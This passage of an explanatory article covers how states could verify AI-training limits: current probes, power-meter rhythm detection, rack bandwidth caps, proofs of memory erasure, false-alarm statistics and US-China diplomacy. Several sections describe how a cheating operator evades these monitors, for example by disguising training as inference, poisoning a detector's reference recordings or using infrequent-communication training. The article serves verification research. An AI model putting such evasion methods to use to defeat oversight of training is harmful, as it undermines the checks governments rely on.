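They then disguised training as inference in four ways. After learning from three of the disguises, the program caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth mixed inference with fine-tuning of a small adapter. That disguise makes the update very short, and the program caught it only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip during the update, but they wrote the rule knowing which disguise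 it had to defeat. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%.

### Learn only the permitted work

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a detector that is trained only on permitted work and flags everything else. With this method, the verifier doesn't have to guess how the prover will cheat, as it would if it trained the detector on examples of cheating.

Kimpson clamped a current probe to one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways:

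- alternating with inference in short time slots
- running alongside inference, in the capacity that inference left spare
- varying the timing of the training steps
- padding the steps
- lowering the chip's power limit

The detector cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the current but not its size. It then repeatedly split the permitted windows into groups at random values. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

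The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including the disguised ones, although it had been given no examples of training. In a separate test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary inference. The monitor found all of them, a median of 3.0 seconds after each episode's first training step.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during the real inference, which lasted less than half an hour. That is too short to show how often a busy chip would trigger false alarms, and the data are consistent with as many as six an hour.

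### How a bad recording blinds the monitor

Each chip has its own electrical signature, so the verifier has to record permitted work on the prover's hardware. This gives the prover a chance to corrupt the reference. Kimpson's reference had one set of recordings to teach the detector and another to set the threshold, and errors in them had very different effects:

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Alarms on permitted work |
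|---|---|---|
| Complete | Monitor caught all 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Only answer generation in both sets | Alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 began | Almost constant while the chip was idle |
| Only answer generation in the teaching set, idle time also in the threshold set | Monitor missed all 188 | None |
| Training in 5% of the threshold set | Detector missed the best-hidden run | Fewer than with a clean recording |

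The error in the second row is easy to notice because the monitor is nearly always in alarm. In the last two rows, the monitor stays quiet, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. A detector that was not trained on idle time gives it high scores, which push the threshold above the scores of hidden training. A prover can raise the threshold deliberately by training briefly while the inspectors record. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to 340 clean ones was enough to hide the run that shared the chip with inference at full speed.

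The detector also fails to recognize training if the examples it learns from include training workloads, because it then classifies training as permitted. Once training made up 7% of those examples, the detector flagged no part of a full fine-tuning run.

The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This exposes the error in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but not the error in the last row, where it flagged over 99% of undisguised training and missed the disguised run. The test therefore has to include training that resembles inference as closely as possible. Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a detector based on four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

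### From one chip to a building

Kimpson used one GPU and one model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A commercial service runs many models for many kinds of customers, and the verifier would need a recording of each kind of work. Nobody tried to design a disguise to defeat this detector, and the test left out the adapter disguise that had troubled Gargiulo and Kulp. The best-hidden run scored only slightly above the threshold. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and a harmless program that was not on the list kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

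A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange gradients, roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for this rhythm in the power readings. The rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so the paper uses a sonar method for tracking a tone as its frequency changes. The method needs only two readings a second, and it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

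Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so a developer would need roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

All of these figures come from simulated power readings. The researchers assumed that the chips train in step, which newer training methods don't require, and they did not model a battery large enough to smooth the building's power draw and so erase the rhythm. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

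### Limit the connections between racks

Besides detecting training, the verifier can slow it down. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that data centers physically remove the compute network, which carries gradients between racks. Inspectors could confirm this by looking for cables. Inference could mostly continue because each request can stay within one rack, though some operators would have to rewrite software that splits requests across racks.

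Removing those cables is not enough, because the front-end network could carry gradients instead. The gradient for a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. An ordinary 400-gigabit-per-second link would send it in 20 seconds. If the verifier also limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, sending it would take about 28 hours. Normal training exchanges gradients at every step, so it would become impractically slow.

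Inference fits within this limit, but only narrowly. At the rate in the earlier example of 256 H100s, a rack of 72 chips would produce about 108,000 tokens per second. The text would take up less than half a megabyte per second, but the usual 250 bytes of labels per token would bring the traffic to 27 megabytes per second. The operator would have to trim the labels or compress the traffic. A service that generates video would need a higher limit, which would also give a cheater more room.

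Chipmakers could instead build limits into the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes restricting a chip's bandwidth, the size of its fast on-chip memory and how quickly it responds, in ways that software could not get around. This would require new chips, whereas a connection limit works on the racks data centers already have.

### Training that rarely communicates

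The main weakness of a connection limit is that training doesn't have to exchange gradients at every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model, or *replica*, and trains it separately for many steps. The groups then average the changes to each weight. If a weight starts at 2.00 and ends at 2.10 in one replica and 2.06 in another, the average change is 0.08, and both replicas continue from 2.08.

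SparseLoCo, described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), also compresses the changes before sending them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it in *Covenant-72B* (2026) to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. In each block of 4,096 weights, a replica sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The replica kept most of what it had not sent and added it to the next round, so small changes that persisted were eventually sent.

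Up to 20 replicas, each with at least eight B200 chips, took part at a time. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then communicated for about 70 seconds. The finished model scored 67.1% on a standard test of general knowledge. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in one data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The finished model did worse than Llama-2-70B on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled.

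As a rough estimate, the 10-megabyte limit would slow a frontier model's training about tenfold with the same compression. With a trillion weights, each compressed update is about 27 gigabytes and takes 46 minutes to send. If a rack needs 10 seconds per step, the 30 steps between updates take 5 minutes, so the rack would need 51 minutes for 5 minutes of useful work.

This estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes 10 seconds per step, but the Covenant replicas took 40, and at that speed the same limit would slow training only about threefold. But the estimate also leaves out downloads. In the Covenant run, every replica downloaded the updates of all the others. With 20 replicas, that would be about 520 gigabytes and take more than 14 hours, slowing training about 170-fold. A server that added up the updates and compressed the total again would reduce the downloads, with an unknown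 loss of accuracy.

It is also unclear how well the method works with many more replicas. A site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks of 72, and Covenant's results with 20 replicas are weak evidence of how well 1,400 would learn together. Researchers have put far more effort into conventional training, so methods with infrequent communication probably have more room to improve.

Even if the limit slowed training on monitored chips tenfold, most of the danger would still come from those chips. If 0.1% of the world's chips are hidden, the slowed 99.9% could still do about 100 times as much training as the hidden ones. The limit would have to slow training about a thousandfold to make the monitored chips no more useful to a cheater than the hidden ones.

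A small run can also fit inside one rack and need no outside connection, so the connection limit would not stop it. At the 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip assumed earlier, 72 chips would do 10^22 FLOP in four days and 10^24 in about 13 months.

### Wipe the memory and prove it

A training run has to store its changing weights, so if the verifier can force a rack to erase its memory regularly, the run loses its progress unless the prover has saved it elsewhere. Cankaya includes memory challenges and wipes as additional defenses in the design based on network taps. The challenges described earlier show that a GPU's memory holds an approved model, and a wipe is meant to show that it holds nothing else.

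The verifier can't simply trust the prover's software to report that it erased everything. A *proof of secure erasure* forces the machine to fill its memory with data the verifier can check:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, the *seed*.
2. The machine calculates a long series of values from the seed and fills its memory with them. It computes each value by hashing earlier ones, so it can't produce a late value without working through those before it.
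3. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for the reply.
4. A machine that kept other data in those locations has to recompute the missing values, and its answer arrives too late.

*Memory Wipes* describes the first test of this method by Amodo Design, the firm building the traffic-recording pilot. Amodo's processor could compute 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply. Amodo therefore arranged the values so that recomputing any one the verifier might request would take at least 65,536 hashes. A processor about 1.6 times as fast could recompute a value in time, but Amodo expects real replies to take much less than a millisecond, so the verifier could shorten the deadline.

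The protection requires the machine to compute many intermediate values and then discard them. In one version, it had to compute about 2,000 values for each one it stored, so filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections and filling them in parallel made this much faster. Scaling up from its tests, Amodo Design estimates that a server tray with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. The firm has not measured this on a GB200, and it had to correct its first published results because its calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

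Disks take far longer to fill. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160. Filling one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks would need about 24 hours. Amodo is looking at writing to several disks at once and at data centers that keep storage outside the servers.

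Wiping always leaves some memory untouched, because the wiping program itself takes up space. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory. It hopes to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped on a large system, enough to hold under 4% of one compressed update from the earlier example. Disks are harder to wipe because they contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. A prover that rewrote its disks' control software might hide data there, possibly more than 100 terabytes across a rack. This is another reason to keep disks out of the racks.

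### Why the two work better together

If the verifier only limits a rack's connections, the lab could still train on that rack alone for months, so the verifier also needs to wipe its memory. Wipes aren't enough without the connection limit, because the lab could copy the weights to another machine beforehand and load them back in seconds. With both measures, the lab has to reload the weights over a slow cable after each wipe.

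Suppose the rack may load an approved model over a fast link after each wipe, because the verifier can check the model's hash, but all other data is subject to the 10-megabyte limit. A cheating rack would have to reload the approved model and then every change that training had made to it. Each update can be small, but a long run changes nearly all the weights. At one byte per weight, reloading them would take 28 hours, so a rack wiped once a day would never finish.

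If the prover could compress the changes to 2 bits per weight, they would total 250 gigabytes and take about seven hours to load. The verifier would then have to wipe each rack about every six hours. If each wipe took 43 minutes, wiping would use about 12% of the operator's chip time. A limit of 5 megabytes per second would double the loading time and let the verifier wipe half as often.

The connection limit also makes wiping easier to organize. Amodo warns that a prover could move data from one device to another unless the verifier wipes all of them at once. The cable restricts such moves between racks, so an operator could wipe its racks in turn and keep serving customers. Chips within a rack exchange data very quickly, so the operator still has to wipe the whole rack at once.

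This combination does not stop a lab from generating reinforcement-learning attempts on monitored chips and updating the weights at a hidden site. The attempts are text, which is small enough to pass easily through the bandwidth limit, and the hidden site could send back its changes as a small adapter. At 10 megabytes per second, a three-gigabyte adapter would arrive in five minutes, much too quickly for wipes to prevent its use. The verifier would still need taps and reruns to notice that the rack was running an unapproved model.

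## Judge an alarm and decide what follows

The current monitor that Kimpson tested on one chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 27,000 false alarms a day (10,000 × 24 / 8.8), or one every three seconds, which is more than any team of inspectors could investigate.

A rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. If false alarms come at random, a true rate anywhere from one every 350 hours to one every 95 minutes could plausibly have produced the one alarm in 8.8 hours. Across the whole site, that means about 700 to 150,000 false alarms a day. For a chip that is busy generating answers, Kimpson can rule out only rates above 6.3 an hour, which would mean 1.5 million a day across the site.

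Longer recordings would narrow the range. If a monitor raises no alarm in n chip-hours of permitted work, its false-alarm rate is below 3/n per chip-hour, with 95% confidence. To show that a site with 10,000 GPUs would average fewer than one false alarm a day, the verifier needs 720,000 chip-hours without a false alarm. The site could supply them in three days, if inspectors made sure nobody trained models there during that time.

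### Let the evidence add up

The verifier can also wait for more evidence before it treats a reading as an alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cuts a building's power readings into five-minute stretches and gives each a number p, the share of simulated honest stretches that look at least as much like training as that stretch does. If every p of 1% or less set off an alarm, an honest building would have about three false alarms a day.

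The paper instead converts each p into a score, 1/(2√p), and multiplies the scores together. A stretch with p = 25% scores 1, which leaves the product unchanged. A stretch with p = 1% scores 5, and one with p = 81% scores about 0.56. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, so it takes five stretches in a row at 1% to trigger it (5^5 = 3,125).

Honest stretches score 1 on average, so the product of the scores has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, an honest building's product then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, three set off the alarm. This protection against false alarms delays detection. Against the best disguise, the test flagged 44% of training runs within an hour and 75% within six hours.

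The theorem assumes that each stretch's score does not depend on the previous one's. If a company ran bulk jobs in a steady rhythm for a week, its scores would break that assumption, and their product would climb past any threshold.

### When cheating is rare, most alarms are false

An alarm is weaker evidence when cheating is rare. Suppose a site hides training in one week out of 1,000, and a check catches it 99% of the time but gives a false alarm in 1% of honest weeks. In 100,000 weeks, the check raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true.

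Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the odds of cheating before the alarm by the ratio of the chance of an alarm if the prover is cheating to the chance if it is honest. Here the odds are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 99, so the odds after the alarm are about 1 to 10. If a separate check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, multiplying by 99 again brings the probability of cheating to 91%. If a third such check does too, the probability is 99.9%.

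The multiplication works only if the checks go wrong for different reasons. Suppose an operator installs new inference software that changes both the chips' current and their network traffic. If such changes cause the second check to give a false alarm in half the cases where the first one does, the second alarm raises the probability only from 9% to 16%. A rerun of the recorded work pairs better with a current probe, because unusual software still passes a rerun if it produces the right answers.

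The two governments will also start with different estimates of how likely cheating is. An American analyst who thinks China cheats in one week out of 100 would be 99% sure of cheating after two alarms. A Chinese official who thinks the true figure is one week in 100,000 would put the chance at 9% after the same two alarms, and both would have reasoned correctly. An agreement therefore has to specify in advance how many failed checks, and of which kinds, trigger each response.

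### A fault, a bug or a violation

Most failures have several possible causes, and the signal often does not distinguish them. In Kimpson's experiment, hidden training, open training and ordinary non-AI programs all got similar scores, so a higher score was not evidence of training. The detector also flagged a run that computed weight updates and discarded them all. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an "anomaly" under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation.

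| What went wrong | Innocent cause | Violation it could hide | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server stops sending attestations | A crash or a power cut | Training during the gap | Power readings for those minutes |
| A stored file does not match its hash | A failed disk | Destroyed records of training | A second copy, stored elsewhere |
| A rerun gives a different answer | The log has the wrong batch size | An unapproved model | Reruns with other batch sizes |
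| The current probe raises an alarm | New inference software | Hidden training | A rerun of the work recorded for that time |
| A chip is missing from its site | The operator scrapped it | A secret data center | The remains of the chip |

Regular patterns in a building's power readings can also have innocent causes. For example, the power controller on an Nvidia A100 card makes the current rise and fall every two or three seconds when the load varies. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of known instrument signals to discard. A verifier could keep a similar list for each building, but a prover that knew the list could adjust its training to match a pattern on it.

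Ordinary faults can also hide cheating. An earlier calculation found that 3,000 reruns have a 95% chance of exposing a prover that falsifies 0.1% of its records, but it assumed that every failed rerun meant cheating. Suppose ordinary faults also spoil 0.1% of reruns. An honest prover would then produce three failures on average, and the verifier would have to wait for eight failures before raising an alarm to keep the risk of a false accusation near 1%. A prover that also falsifies 0.1% of its records would produce six failures on average and reach eight only about a quarter of the time. The verifier would need about 22,000 reruns to restore the 95% chance of detection.

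Tracing each fault to its cause works better than counting faults. If the log has the wrong batch size, for example, one of the other possible sizes will reproduce the answer exactly, which would almost never happen if the answer had come from an unapproved model. For faults that nobody can trace, the agreement could give each site a small yearly allowance of unexplained chip-hours and require the operator to switch off chips to make up any excess, regardless of intent. An honest operator with unreliable disks would lose some chip time, but it could avoid that by keeping a second copy of the data.

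### From a second look to an accusation

The response to an alarm can escalate in four steps, and at each one both sides give away more.

| Step | What it can settle | What the prover reveals | What the verifier reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Whether the fault has passed | Almost nothing new | That a reading looked odd |
| Open more samples | Whether the records account for the chips' time | More data to the sealed room, and a verdict outside it | Which hours it suspects |
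| Inspect the site | Whether the machines match the registry and the log | The layout, the staff and unrelated work | Which building it suspects |
| Accuse | Nothing by itself | Its defense, if it offers one | How it found out |

The first two steps can be automatic. If each of the 27,000 daily alarms required rerunning one minute of one GPU's work, the reruns would keep about 19 GPUs busy all day, which would fit in the sealed room. With 1.5 million daily alarms, the reruns would need more than 1,000 GPUs, which would not fit. When the verifier asks for more samples, it can mix the suspect records with several thousand random ones so the prover does not learn which hours it is investigating.

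An inspection burdens the prover more. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and security, published a model agreement in 2026 in which a technical office run by both countries compares chip records with other monitoring data. The office can ask for *managed access*, an arms-control term for a visit in which the host may cover or lock away unrelated equipment. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences are.

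A thousand chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so an inspection that takes six weeks to arrange would come too late to stop it.

A right to demand an inspection may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member call for a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one accuses another state, and it loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing. Governments can hold talks before taking that step. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body of officials and industry experts that would consult after an incident and review what happened, modeled on existing U.S.-China talks about military encounters at sea.

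Researchers have worked least on what should happen after an accusation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, ends its analysis when the verifier detects a violation, without specifying a response or covering what response would deter cheating. It also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Responding to a false alarm can be dangerous. Under Plan A, some Chinese data centers would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such valuable and exposed assets would tempt each government to strike or seize them first during a false alarm. When the evidence might be wrong, it is much safer to use reversible penalties, such as switching off the suspect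 racks until both sides have examined the records.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect the shock of an underground explosion but could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

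According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 6% chance of reaching the test, and seven a 14% chance. If five of the tremors had been tests, the chances of reaching at least one would have been 28% and 55%. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no technical threshold separates three from seven. Whether a 28% chance of exposure deters a government from testing depends on what that government fears, and whether it satisfies the other government depends on how much harm a few secret tests could do.

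A quota does have one advantage over challenge inspections. Both sides expect the visits, so requesting one is less of an accusation.

For AI, the usefulness of a quota of that size would depend on the false-alarm rate. A site with 10,000 GPUs and 27,000 alarms a day would have about 10 million a year. If a rerun wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, it would leave 10,000, and seven inspections would be nearly useless. If a second, independent check also wrongly confirmed one in 1,000, only ten would remain, and seven inspections would cover most of them. Engineers can therefore do much to make a small quota acceptable, but they cannot decide how many unresolved alarms a government should tolerate.

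### Assurance against secrecy

The War on the Rocks article uses the 1963 dispute to argue that the problems of verifying AI make one another worse. Every measure that gives the verifier more assurance may expose valuable secrets. Measures that protect the secrets leave doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more assurance. Better AI makes both sides of the problem larger, because software that is good at finding a hidden training run is also good at inferring other things from the same data.

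The argument draws on research into why arms control is rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that the access an inspector needs can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a war. This problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work share a building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which satellites can count, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A data center falls between them because it is large and easy to see, but one cluster may serve customers, scientists and spies.

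Reports that look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information together. A series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The prover also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same data with software ten years from now. The article proposes *filterability* as a remedy, meaning that the prover should be able to confirm for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The article calls it conjecture whether this can work against a state.

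Routine checks of declared work can give a verifier more assurance without exposing much secret information. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, reveals almost nothing about the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing good enough today for low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale, but thinks the most sensitive ones will need serious investment in data-center security. Old data also varies in what it can reveal. Hashes that each cover many packets will probably reveal little to a future analyst, but a stored recording of a chip's current may reveal more as analysis software improves.

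The argument that more assurance means less secrecy is stronger for alarms, because the prover resolves an alarm by revealing more. But this also means that a detector with fewer false alarms improves both. The argument is strongest for undeclared sites. If the verifier suspects that a military base hides a data center, no cryptographic proof can show that it does not. Someone has to go inside, and will see whatever else is there.

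The scheme also depends on both governments wanting it. The article assumes an agreement to warn each other of large training runs, which is less demanding than a limit on them. Even so, according to the article, a state would have little reason to join if it thought a short lead in AI could become permanent.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Sam Altman said before the September 2026 summit that a US-China deal on AI could be "like a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that by then the two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should control nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to resume talks, and American officials hoped for a working group with technical experts and the authority to negotiate. After delays, AI instead became one item in a meeting about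 trade.

The September summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

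A more basic problem with the channel is that neither government regularly receives the information it would have to pass on, as Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and neither does the White House accord. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share that power, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a model. If an American monitor raised an alarm about a Chinese site, officials in Beijing might not know what was happening there either.

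Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding that humans should control major military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

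Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. They examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

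Friedman doubts that any of this will produce an agreement. Verification can show whether a state is keeping its promise, but it cannot make the promise attractive. Plan A would share algorithms with China and give its companies time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Both sides would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Plan A estimates a 3–15% chance that its agreement will happen, and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman prefers to begin with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back.

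Other American skeptics think a deal may be unnecessary. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and concludes that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. A unilateral slowdown would need no foreign inspectors, but it could last only as long as the lead did.

China's doubts show mostly in disputes over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that continues, attestation by American chips will cover a shrinking share of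 China's computing, and methods that work from outside the chip will matter more.

The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Measuring false alarms would be a good place to start. Each country could run the same public models on its own chips, record months of ordinary inference, and count how often the same detector raised an alarm. Comparing the results would show both countries how many false alarms to expect under a real agreement, without requiring them to reveal secrets or accept inspections.
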